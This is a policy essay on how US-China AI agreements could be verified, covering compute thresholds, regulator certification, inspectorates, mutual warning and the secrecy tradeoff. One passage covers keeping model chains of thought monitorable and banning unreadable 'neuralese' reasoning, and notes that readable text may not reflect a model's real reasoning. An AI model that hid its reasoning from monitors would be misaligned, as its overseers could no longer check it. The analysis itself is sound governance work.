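In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent presented this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of it.

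Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a bilateral channel for AI incidents. It also lists the lease of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, which is much easier to check than either AI arrangement. The White House announced the same two AI arrangements but called the technology "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

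Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not quote any guardrails. It reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

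The next day, Bessent described a further agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention this agreement.

| Statement | What would breach it | Who could see the breach |
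|---|---|---|
| Exchange views on AI in November 2026 | No meeting by the end of the month | Both governments, immediately |
| Set up a channel for AI incidents | No working channel or, if there is a duty to use it, an unreported incident | Both governments can see whether the channel exists. At first, perhaps only the developer knows about an unreported incident |
| Minimum guardrails | Nothing anyone could identify, until the two sides say what the guardrails are | Nobody |
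| Keep AI under human control | Presumably a government letting a system run out of control | The developer first, then its government |
| Involve humans in military decisions | A major operation that an AI system launched by itself | The commanders of the state that launched it |

The incident channel could become checkable with fairly little work. For example, the two governments could agree to report, within 72 hours of discovery, any case in which an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. The victim would often have its own evidence, as Australia might have had from its servers in the Medicare case, and could compare it with what the other government reported, if anything. It would still be hard to prove when the other government found out. If an incident stayed within one country's borders, the other government would have no evidence of its own to compare.

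Bessent's military agreement is much harder to check. The target of an attack can see the missiles or drones but not who decided to send them. "Involved" might mean that an officer studies each target for an hour, or approves a list of a hundred in a few seconds. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. The two countries made a similar pledge in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons.

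This is a poor record by the standards of arms control, but Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thinks those standards are wrong for the September arrangements. The arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not restrain either country's AI development. Lonergan classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. A hotline, for example, can be useful even if no one can prove that the other side would answer.

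The dialogue could also take on work that is already verifiable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries share selected information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous capabilities. This is a transfer of knowledge, which Harack and colleagues consider verifiable today. Each side can try out the test methods it receives, but it cannot be sure that the other has shared its best ones.

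### Four harder commitments

A ban on training above a compute threshold can be checked against more physical evidence than most commitments. The War on the Rocks article calls compute "moderately transparent", because data centres and their power sources are visible, and an agreement could compel operators to produce usage logs. At declared sites, the ban counts as a rule on data-centre computations, so Harack and colleagues would expect it to become verifiable after some years of work.

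The agreement would still have to define a training run. If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, stops, and continues a month later with another 8 × 10²³, a rule that counts each run separately misses the total of 1.6 × 10²⁴. Counting all the computation that went into the weights would catch it, but the verifier would then need the model's whole training history. The parties would also have to decide whether reinforcement learning counts and how to convert between operations at different numerical precisions, since a chip can do more operations per second at lower precision.

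Under a duty to evaluate models before deployment, the date of a public release is easy to check, but use inside a company or a ministry is not publicly visible. A verifier would also want to confirm that the developer ran the tests, that the tested model is the deployed one, and that the tests measured the danger. Tamper-evident records could help with the first two. The third is hard to confirm because the science is immature, as Cotra described, and a foreign reviewer would have even less opportunity than METR to explore what a result means. A treaty could reasonably require states to carry out an agreed set of tests and hand over the results, but it could not yet require them to show that a model is safe.

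Limits on research are even harder to check, because an AI agent that improves a training algorithm writes code much as any other programming agent does, and testing a new idea may take only a small experiment. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems carry out themselves. The think tank IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures.

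Automation could make prohibited research somewhat easier to notice. Thousands of AI agents need chips around the clock, which human researchers do not, and the agents' work leaves records. A verifier with access to a declared site might be able to check how much of the site's computing capacity went to such agents. Small projects, and projects at undeclared sites, would leave far less evidence.

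A rule is also easier to check if it applies to the system that research produces. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* lists rules that the United States and China might agree on. One is to keep models' chains of thought monitorable and not to develop frontier AI with "neuralese" architectures. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, and neuralese would replace that text with internal numbers that people cannot read. Whether a model uses text or neuralese depends on its design, so a reviewer who could examine the model at a declared data centre would know what to look for. It is harder to determine whether readable text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

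Limits on AI weapons are the hardest to check. Inspectors can count drones, as they once counted missiles, but whether a drone chooses its own target depends on software that soldiers could replace after the inspectors leave. Armed forces also have good reason to hide that software from rivals, who could exploit its faults. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons to remain politically difficult even with the best available methods.

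The Shenzhen pledge on military decisions belongs with these weapons limits, although it came before any agreement on training or evaluation. It may have come first because both governments already wanted to keep their commanders in charge. A pledge that requires neither side to give anything up needs little verification, but for the same reason it is weak evidence that they could agree to one that requires a sacrifice.

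### Where the proposals set the threshold

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. It defines a compute threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible. The threshold can be a total, in FLOP, or a processing speed, in FLOP per second. Speed is simpler to check because inspectors can work it out from the number and type of chips. To check a total, they need to know what the chips did over weeks or months, but a limit on the total interferes less with other uses of the same hardware.

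The main proposals prohibit training above very different total amounts of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues set it at 10²⁵, and Miotti and colleagues set it at 10²⁷, as does Aguirre. The table converts each total into the number of H100 chips needed to reach it in 29 days at 40 per cent of peak speed, and assumes about 10 megawatts of power for every 10,000 chips.

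| Proposal | Training prohibited above | H100s that reach the limit in 29 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 1 megawatt |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1,000 megawatts |

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The two lower limits would forbid repeating that run, while a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP would allow one 26 times as large. Koonin's 70-billion-weight model, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, exceeds Scher and colleagues' limit but is under all the others.

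These limits reflect different aims. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous advances while preserving access to current AI applications, so they set their limit well below the frontier. A limit of 10²⁷ allows development to continue for longer but is safe only if the serious danger lies above it. The lower limit has a larger margin of safety but covers many more organisations, including some that have never come near the frontier. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as the threshold falls and more actors can breach it. Hidden sites also become harder to find.

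The proposals add lower tiers at which training is legal but requires monitoring or a licence. These tiers help with measurement as well as safety. Suppose a verifier knows only that 1,000 H100s ran for 29 days. The chips would have performed 7.5 × 10²³ operations at 30 per cent of peak speed and 1.25 × 10²⁴ at 50 per cent, so the verifier cannot tell whether the run crossed a limit of 10²⁴. If that were the only limit, the developer would not have to disclose the run until it crossed it. A lower tier would require the developer to report the run from the start, so the verifier would have better records.

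### Whether compute still measures danger

Better algorithms make compute a less reliable proxy for danger, and a short calculation shows how quickly a fixed limit can go out of date. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third every year. If it takes C₀ today, then after t years it takes

C = C₀ / 3ᵗ

An ability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. A treaty that fixed its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop covering that ability after about 2.1 years, even if everyone complied.

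Export controls add to the pressure to use less compute. Kyle Chan's written testimony to the US House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party describes how Chinese developers have reduced the compute and memory their models need. For example, DeepSeek's "sparse attention", which other laboratories have adopted, reduces the computation needed to relate the parts of a text to each other. States that are short of chips have the most to gain from such methods, and a treaty that limited compute would give every party the same incentive to use them.

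Developers can also move computation out of the training run. A reasoning model may improve its answer by working on it longer, and the extra operations count as inference, not training. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's ability, while its own training run may stay far below the threshold. Distillation needs a capable model to copy from, but many already exist, and developers have published the weights of some.

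Drafters could respond by writing broader rules. They could count the large model's compute towards the small model's total, limit inference as well as training, and lower the threshold on a schedule. The research limits that Scher and colleagues propose would also slow algorithmic progress, if states could enforce them. But verifying broader rules requires more evidence. To count the large model's compute, a verifier has to know where the small model's training data came from, and it cannot reliably tell from text which model wrote it.

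Harack and colleagues reply that AI has to run on hardware however efficient algorithms become, and that specialised chips run it much better than other kinds. They therefore expect control over chips to stay relevant even if the relative costs of inputs or the methods of AI change. This is a sound argument for monitoring chips, but it doesn't show that any particular number of FLOP will stay meaningful.

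The alternative to counting the operations used in training is to measure a model's ability directly. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, the American Executive Order 14409 defines a "covered frontier model" by a classified benchmark of its skill in cyberattacks. Such a test tracks the danger more closely than a count of operations. But China could not check American compliance with a test it is not allowed to see, and if the test were public, developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. A test also requires an existing model, whereas a compute limit can stop a training run before it is finished.

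Compute is a worse measure of danger than a good test of ability would be, but states have a better chance of checking it. The case for a compute threshold is strongest at declared sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring individual chips does not become less effective as the threshold falls. They argue that the search for hidden chips would fail first. An agreement that relied on compute would need a way to revise its limit every year or two. States with many chips and states with efficient algorithms would want different revisions, so the parties would also have to agree on who decides.

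## Who does the reviewing

How much scrutiny a state accepts will depend on who checks compliance with a compute limit and proposes new limits. Outsiders can review a state directly, by visiting facilities, counting chips and examining records themselves, or indirectly, by reviewing the national regulator that does this work. In an indirect review, they check whether the regulator's rules match the agreed standard, whether it has the engineers and legal powers to apply them, and whether it does apply them.

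Direct review of a country with 200 large data centres requires access to all 200, which hold commercial and perhaps military secrets. Indirect review may need only a few weeks in the regulator's offices and a sample of its files. It costs less and reveals less, but a dishonest government can prepare the files to mislead reviewers. The main designs differ in how they combine direct and indirect review, and in whether the reviewers work for an international body or a rival country.

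### Certifying the regulator

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes jurisdictional certification, in which an international body reviews a state's regulation instead of its companies. This International AI Organization would first write minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, every state would license models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with more than a set amount of compute, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data centre would have to account for the advanced chips it bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

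Auditors would then check whether a state had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. A state that passed would receive a certificate. Trading partners would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments normally prefer to leave the work of punishing a violator to others. Under this condition, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so governments would have to coordinate to avoid punishing the violator. Such an agreement is harder to start, however, and could collapse if a few large markets left.

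Civil aviation already works much like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how governments oversee their airlines and airports, and publishes the results. National authorities act on its standards, though ICAO itself cannot ban a country's airlines. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep a country's airlines out if that country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards. In 2021 the FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating, and Mexican airlines could not add American routes until it restored the rating in 2023. Because the downgrade restricted even well-run airlines, they had a reason to press their government for a better regulator.

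A country that does badly in an audit can also get help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which issues 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, has a harder job, because some governments profit from the crimes they are supposed to prevent. In its mutual evaluations, experts from other countries read a state's laws and then visit to interview officials and banks. They grade the laws and, separately, 11 outcomes that indicate whether the laws work. The separate grading of outcomes is the part most worth copying for AI. For example, a country can improve its grade for laws by passing a statute on confiscating criminal assets, but it has to actually confiscate assets to improve its grade for outcomes.

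The FATF puts a state on its grey list if the state has serious weaknesses but promises to fix them, and then monitors its progress. It puts the worst cases on a black list. Banks elsewhere treat business with a listed country as riskier, which costs the country money without any court order.

Measured results have improved under both systems, but it is hard to tell how much the reviews contributed. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but they add that trends in money laundering itself are hard to assess. Aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 while passenger numbers rose many thousandfold, but jet engines, radar and better training must account for much of that improvement.

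The main attraction of having national regulators monitor AI companies is that no foreigner has to enter a leading developer's laboratory. The regulator acts as a "firewall" between the company's secrets and the international body. States that cannot afford a regulator could ask the international body to monitor their companies, which might also make the results more believable. When Hans Blix headed the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, he compared his inspectors to a lift company's and remarked that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not have the same credibility.

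Blix's comparison also applies to certification, which relies on a government's own inspections even when that government is the suspect. Trager and colleagues limit their design to civilian AI, which excludes anything built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government could therefore pass every audit and still carry out a forbidden training run by moving it to a ministry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions like the EU's recur across the countries in its sample. Defence rules are also often unpublished, so an outsider cannot tell whether a country has any.

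Trager and colleagues reply that companies do most frontier development, that arms control is slow, and that monitoring techniques tested on civilian AI could later be used on military AI. These are good reasons to start with companies, but starting there does not stop a government from reclassifying a project to escape the rules.

A regulator that falsifies its reports is an easier problem, because outsiders can repeat some of its inspections. Suppose it has inspected 200 sites and lied about five. If an outside team picks 20 of the 200 at random, the chance that its sample includes at least one of the five is

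1 − (180 × 179 × 178 × 177 × 176) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.41

The fraction is the chance that all five fall among the 180 sites the team did not pick. With a sample of 60, the team's chance of success rises to about 0.84. Trager and colleagues allow for some direct monitoring of this kind, and certified states could demand it in return for access to chips and markets. They warn that it would be controversial and could make the certificate less attractive.

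Trade pressure is also weaker against the largest AI powers than it was against Mexico. In 2016, the FATF's evaluators rated the United States non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies, but the FATF never put the country on its grey list. AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports nearly a billion downloads of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, which anyone can download and modify. A customs officer has no practical way to tell whether such a model was used to make an imported product. Certification would put the most pressure on states that need other countries' chips and markets, and the least on the United States and China.

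### An international inspectorate

The IAEA shows how a permanent body with its own inspectors can work. Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Each facility keeps an itemised list of its material, recording the amount, form and location. Inspectors visit to count, weigh and measure the material, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

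*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) explains that IAEA analysts compare three kinds of information: what the state provides, what inspectors collect, and what comes from other sources, such as news reports, scientific articles and other states. The agency draws a conclusion about each state roughly once a year. A government that wants to hide something has to make its false declaration agree with the inspectors' measurements and with whatever other countries have seen.

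The accounting rests on a simple balance. For each site and period, the material unaccounted for is

M = (B + A − R) − E

where B is the inventory at the beginning, A is what arrived, R is what left according to the records, and E is what inspectors find at the end. The same sum works for chips. If a data centre begins with 50,000 chips, receives 8,000 and sends away 3,500, it should have 54,500. If inspectors count 54,380, then M is 120. At a plant that processes uranium powder, a small M may reflect nothing worse than measurement error, so safeguards set numerical goals for how large a loss inspectors should be able to detect. Chips have serial numbers, so inspectors could list the 120 that are missing.

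With uranium, the amount and the enrichment are what worries the inspector. With chips it is the use, which an inventory does not show.

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's verification tools. She judged how complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would want it and how long it would take. The three she discusses in detail got very different ratings.

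| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources, which the agency refreshes twice a day and analysts check by hand | Public database of model releases, research papers, patents, leaks and chip shipments | High: independent researchers could build it without any state's consent |
| Voluntary reports beyond what a state's agreement requires, such as extra trade data | Developers publish incident reports, summaries of compute use and results of simulated attacks | Medium: some developers already publish such information, but it depends on their willingness |
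| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a facility | Confidential list of all chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment at a data centre | Low: it needs a central body with the power to demand it |

A database of news and patents is the tool that carries over most easily and needs the least from the reviewed state. It also proves the least, since it can suggest where to look but cannot show that a declaration is complete. The inventory could help show that, but it requires the agency whose creation is in question. Krawec takes no position on whether to create one. She recommends starting to collect overlapping streams of information now and setting up a research initiative on verification, perhaps within an existing body such as the OECD's Global Partnership on AI.

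The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for now, has gone further and drafted an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, verify their use and prohibit dangerous research. In a follow-up paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), the verifier would be a technical body staffed by representatives of certain signatory countries. The paper adds that the choice of verifier affects political viability and security risk, and that countries have to balance these against their need for justified confidence in each other's compliance.

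A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes such an agency article by article. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Every member state would have one vote in a conference that sets policy and budget. An executive council would have 15 seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten that the conference fills by region. A technical secretariat would carry out inspections.

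States would have to move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to a declared site, register its chips, and update the register at least every 90 days. They would report training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency had extended the deadline. The head of the secretariat could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

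The United States and China would have permanent seats on this council but no veto, so eight votes could send inspectors to a suspected site in either country. Such inspections are easier to start under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where an inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council (31 of 41 members) vote to stop it. The AI draft also lets the inspected state approve the inspectors. The agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid delay, but a state could still refuse to approve anyone.

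Even this inspectorate would do part of its work through national agencies. Each state would create or empower an agency to stay in touch with AI researchers and penalise prohibited work, and the international agency would check the results with interviews and its own auditors.

The best argument for an inspectorate is that it examines the facilities itself on behalf of all the members. A small state without spy satellites would not have to take a great power's word that a rival had cheated.

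The IAEA built its system mainly to check states that had given up nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same safeguards. All five wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, but Trager and colleagues point out that powerful states have no such common interest in how to regulate AI. They also expect some governments to use an inspectorate to look for technical secrets, as some apparently did with the IAEA. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) describe a similar organisation. They call adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides "highly difficult", though they think the safety of advanced systems could be a shared interest.

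Chemical weapons offer a more encouraging precedent. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same rules to all its members, and international inspectors verified the destruction of the stockpiles that the United States and Russia had declared. A 2018 nerve agent attack in England, which Britain blamed on Russia, suggested that Russia's declaration had been incomplete. But the United States and Russia had both decided that they could do without these weapons, and neither the United States nor China has decided that about frontier AI.

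Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but they accept that the political will does not exist. They therefore also describe a staged approach that starts with transparency and confidence-building and works up to the full agreement, as arms control has usually done.

### Rivals who review each other

Two states that sign an arms control agreement have nearly always done the inspecting themselves. For *Who Watches?* (2026), written in a research sprint organised by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues counted 99 compliance mechanisms in 31 agreements dating from 1959 to 2015. In 58 of the 61 bilateral mechanisms, the parties inspected each other. Of the 38 multilateral mechanisms, 53 per cent relied on the parties, 26 per cent on a body that the treaty created, and 21 per cent on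 an outside body.

Institutional bodies ran only 21 per cent of the 99 mechanisms, but they ran nine of the 13 used to challenge a state's compliance. About two in five of the mechanisms they ran had this purpose, compared with one in twenty of those the parties ran themselves. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when the parties are in conflict.

The count is good evidence of what governments have been willing to sign. If the United States and China agreed to verify limits on AI, they would probably want to send their own inspectors. But the count is not evidence of which arrangement works best, because it does not measure whether inspectors caught violations and it leaves out failed negotiations. The 99 mechanisms are also not independent choices, because one treaty can contain several, and Washington and Moscow negotiated many of the bilateral treaties.

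Chennery and colleagues recommend bilateral government oversight of AI laboratories for the near term, while states lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate. The bilateral approach fits their count, but inspecting laboratories is a newer problem, since arms inspectors have mostly visited the other government's missiles and bases.

Reciprocal inspection also ends when one party stops taking part. Under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The two countries paused inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty had no permanent inspectorate that could continue the work.

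A joint institution might make reciprocal review of AI somewhat more robust. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) describes one that would run a mutual warning system, in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a set amount of computation before starting it. Both could then proceed under monitoring, so the agreement would restrict them less than a cap on development. Each side would be less likely to be surprised and to respond with a costly emergency programme of its own.

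National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to produce records in which any later change can be detected. A technical secretariat governed jointly by the two countries would receive a narrow selection of these records or reports. It would compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring data, and request access to a site if the evidence suggested a violation. The two governments would agree in advance what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

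Both governments would then argue about the same records, which is better than having two sets of national inspectors write separate reports. But a secretariat in which two rivals have equal power can deadlock over any ambiguous case. The multilateral council in the MIRI-related draft at least has 13 other members who can break a tie.

Daley adds a caveat about who would join. Mutual warning appeals to both sides if they expect development to continue and do not expect a small lead to last. A state that thinks a large lead would give it a lasting, decisive advantage has no incentive to warn the others. Some simple algebra shows how much depends on this. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival will make the next big advance. Being warned of that advance is worth w to the state, and surprising the rival with an advance of its own is worth s. The state gains from mutual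 warning if

p × w > (1 − p) × s

If p is 0.5, the state should join whenever warning is worth more than surprise. A leader that puts p at 0.2 should join only if warning is worth more than four times as much as surprise. Its rival, which is behind, puts p at 0.8 and gains from joining even if warning is worth only a little over a quarter as much as surprise. Both warning and surprise become more valuable as the next advance looks more decisive, but a confident leader mostly notices the value of surprise.

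But leaders may not be that confident. In August 2026, Chatham House noted that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models. A gap that narrow gives each side reason to fear a surprise. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* adds that China appears to treat AI as a means rather than an end, and that its leading developers put less weight on artificial general intelligence. If so, Beijing may not expect any single advance to settle the competition.

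Neither piece of evidence is very strong. The ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, and a government's view of AI could change quickly if its own laboratories made a breakthrough in secret. The best time to agree on mutual warning is while both sides are unsure who is ahead, and nobody knows how long they will remain unsure.

### Watching from a distance

States could also do without inspectors and rely on national technical means, the treaty term for a state's own satellites and intelligence. The United States and the Soviet Union verified their first limits on missile launchers this way in 1972. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites and not to conceal launchers from them. The MIRI-related draft treaty contains similar promises for AI.

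This design has the fewest political obstacles. It requires no negotiations about access, it works on countries that have not joined the agreement, and each government can trust evidence it collected itself. Governments already watch each other's data centres.

Observing a building from outside is little help if forbidden and permitted activities look the same. After joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme, partly in institutes that passed as civilian. Western governments grasped its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. It is similarly hard to tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. An accuser may also have to either expose a source or ask other states to trust the accusation, and most states have no comparable intelligence to check it against.

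How easily satellites could detect a violation depends on the compute limit. A month-long run at the highest of the main proposed limits, 10²⁷ FLOP, draws about 1,000 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a satellite. At the lowest, 10²⁴ FLOP, it draws about one megawatt, as much as many ordinary buildings. Satellites and spies might therefore be enough to verify a very high limit for a while. Even then, a violator could spread the larger run over a year and draw only about 80 megawatts.

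Intelligence is more useful when combined with inspectors. After the 1991 Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the IAEA decided to consider material from national intelligence services, while keeping its ability to judge whether it was true. Krawec's proposed database of open sources could give smaller states and independent researchers a modest version of the same thing.

### States outside the main bargain

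The United States and China depend on other countries for much of their AI hardware. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on them, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. American and Chinese companies also rent or build data centres in the Gulf and South East Asia. Daley accepts that a real version of the mutual warning system would depend on the states that host chips, cloud services and distributed training. If those states were not members, a company could keep a training run out of the secretariat's records by moving it abroad.

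States that make or host AI chips would carry a good part of the burden. Under the MIRI-related draft, a chip factory would have to stop making AI chips if the agency could not monitor it, which could cost Taiwan or South Korea far more than most members. Yet the draft would allocate the ten elected council seats by region, regardless of which states make or host the chips. The IAEA's board reserves places for whichever states are most advanced in nuclear technology at the time, a rule that AI negotiators could adapt. Trager and colleagues suggest doing the same for states with advanced AI industries, balanced by a voice for the others. The reserved seats could also take account of where chip factories and data centres are located.

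Taiwan is the hardest case because China claims it and it has no seat at the UN. Existing bodies have worked around this. The IAEA applies safeguards in Taiwan under an arrangement that includes the United States, and the FATF's regional partner evaluates it under the name "Chinese Taipei". Certification would suit Taiwan better than most other designs, because a body that certifies jurisdictions does not have to say which of them are states.

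Poorer countries have little say in most Western plans. The Next Web (2026) reports that the G7, a group of rich democracies, did not consult the Global South on its "trusted partner" framework for AI. China has offered these countries an organisation they can help to shape. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chatham House reports that the founders include Indonesia, Brazil, South Africa, Russia and Malaysia, which has become a major host of data centres. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The United States is not a member.

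WAICO does not verify anything yet. Chatham House sees it as a way for China to set international norms with the support of the Global South, and notes that China also plans about 5,000 training opportunities through cooperation centres in regional forums. An analyst quoted by the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) thinks even this view overstates WAICO's role in making rules, because governance and standards are only one of its pillars, alongside development and wider access to AI.

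*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, comes closer to a plan for review. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who is also one of Trager's co-authors. The report proposes a platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly and some authority to oversee states. The platform would regularly and publicly assess whether countries kept their commitments, which international conventions would gradually make binding.

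The World Internet Conference report cites models including ICAO's standards and the peer reviews under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in which governments report on their own power plants and answer questions from other governments. This is mostly indirect review, and much of it would fit into the design by Trager and colleagues. But the report criticises export controls, "technological blockades" and rules written by "small cliques", whereas certification in Trager and colleagues' design depends on certified states refusing to trade with the rest. Without that threat, the UN platform would have to rely mainly on publicity, which has less effect on a large state than on a small one.

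Testing standards are an easier place to begin, because American and Chinese regulators could accept each other's test methods without first agreeing on whether either country may withhold chips from the other. According to Caixin Global (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for mutually recognised standards that cover model testing at the launch of WAICO.

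## Showing compliance without giving away secrets

Regulators can compare test methods without revealing much to each other. Most other checks require inspecting data centres, where companies and governments keep secrets. Information that proves compliance can also help a rival, a problem called the transparency-security tradeoff. An inspector who counts the chips in an army's data centre learns whether the army declared them accurately, but also how much computing power it has and how the building is guarded.

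### When no level of inspection suits both sides

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states keep out inspectors who could prove their compliance. The world spent about 2.2 per cent of its output on armed forces in 2016, and rivals who agreed to arm less could save money while keeping the same balance of power. The usual explanation for their failure to agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because states could let in enough inspectors to detect cheating at once, and then neither side would need to trust the other.

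In their model, one state might arm and the other wants to check that it doesn't. In each period, secret arming costs the first state k and succeeds with probability λ. Success leaves it better off by G than if the agreement had collapsed. Keeping the agreement creates a surplus S, which is the most the verifier can pay for compliance and still do better than with no agreement. The verifier detects secret arming with probability τ. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, an agreement can hold if

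[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

The left side is the reward a cheat expects to lose. The cheat loses this reward, S, if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if the arming fails but the verifier notices. The right side is what the cheat expects to gain.

If λ is 0.1, G is 60, k is 1 and S is 10, the verifier needs a detection probability of at least 0.44. If the state can arm a little faster, so that λ is 0.15, the verifier needs about 0.76.

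Transparency also has a maximum, because the more the host reveals, the more the verifier learns that would help it in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point the verifier would gain more by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and a host that foresees this will refuse. If that point is 0.6, any level from the minimum of 0.44 up to 0.6 works with the slower arming. With the faster arming, the host would have to reveal more than it safely can, so there is no agreement even though both sides would prefer one. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that the main results also hold when both states can arm.

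Coe and Vaynman conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. This is more hopeful than the earlier calculation, in which even certain detection could not deter a state that gained more from cheating than it would lose from any penalty. The results differ because here the verifier compensates the other state for complying, using what both sides save, and can stop as soon as it detects a breach.

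The tradeoff is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because the verifier has to look in more places and more closely. It is also worse if the sites hold other secrets or the host is a closed society where little is public. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning the material into bombs, which a state could do at many military bases.

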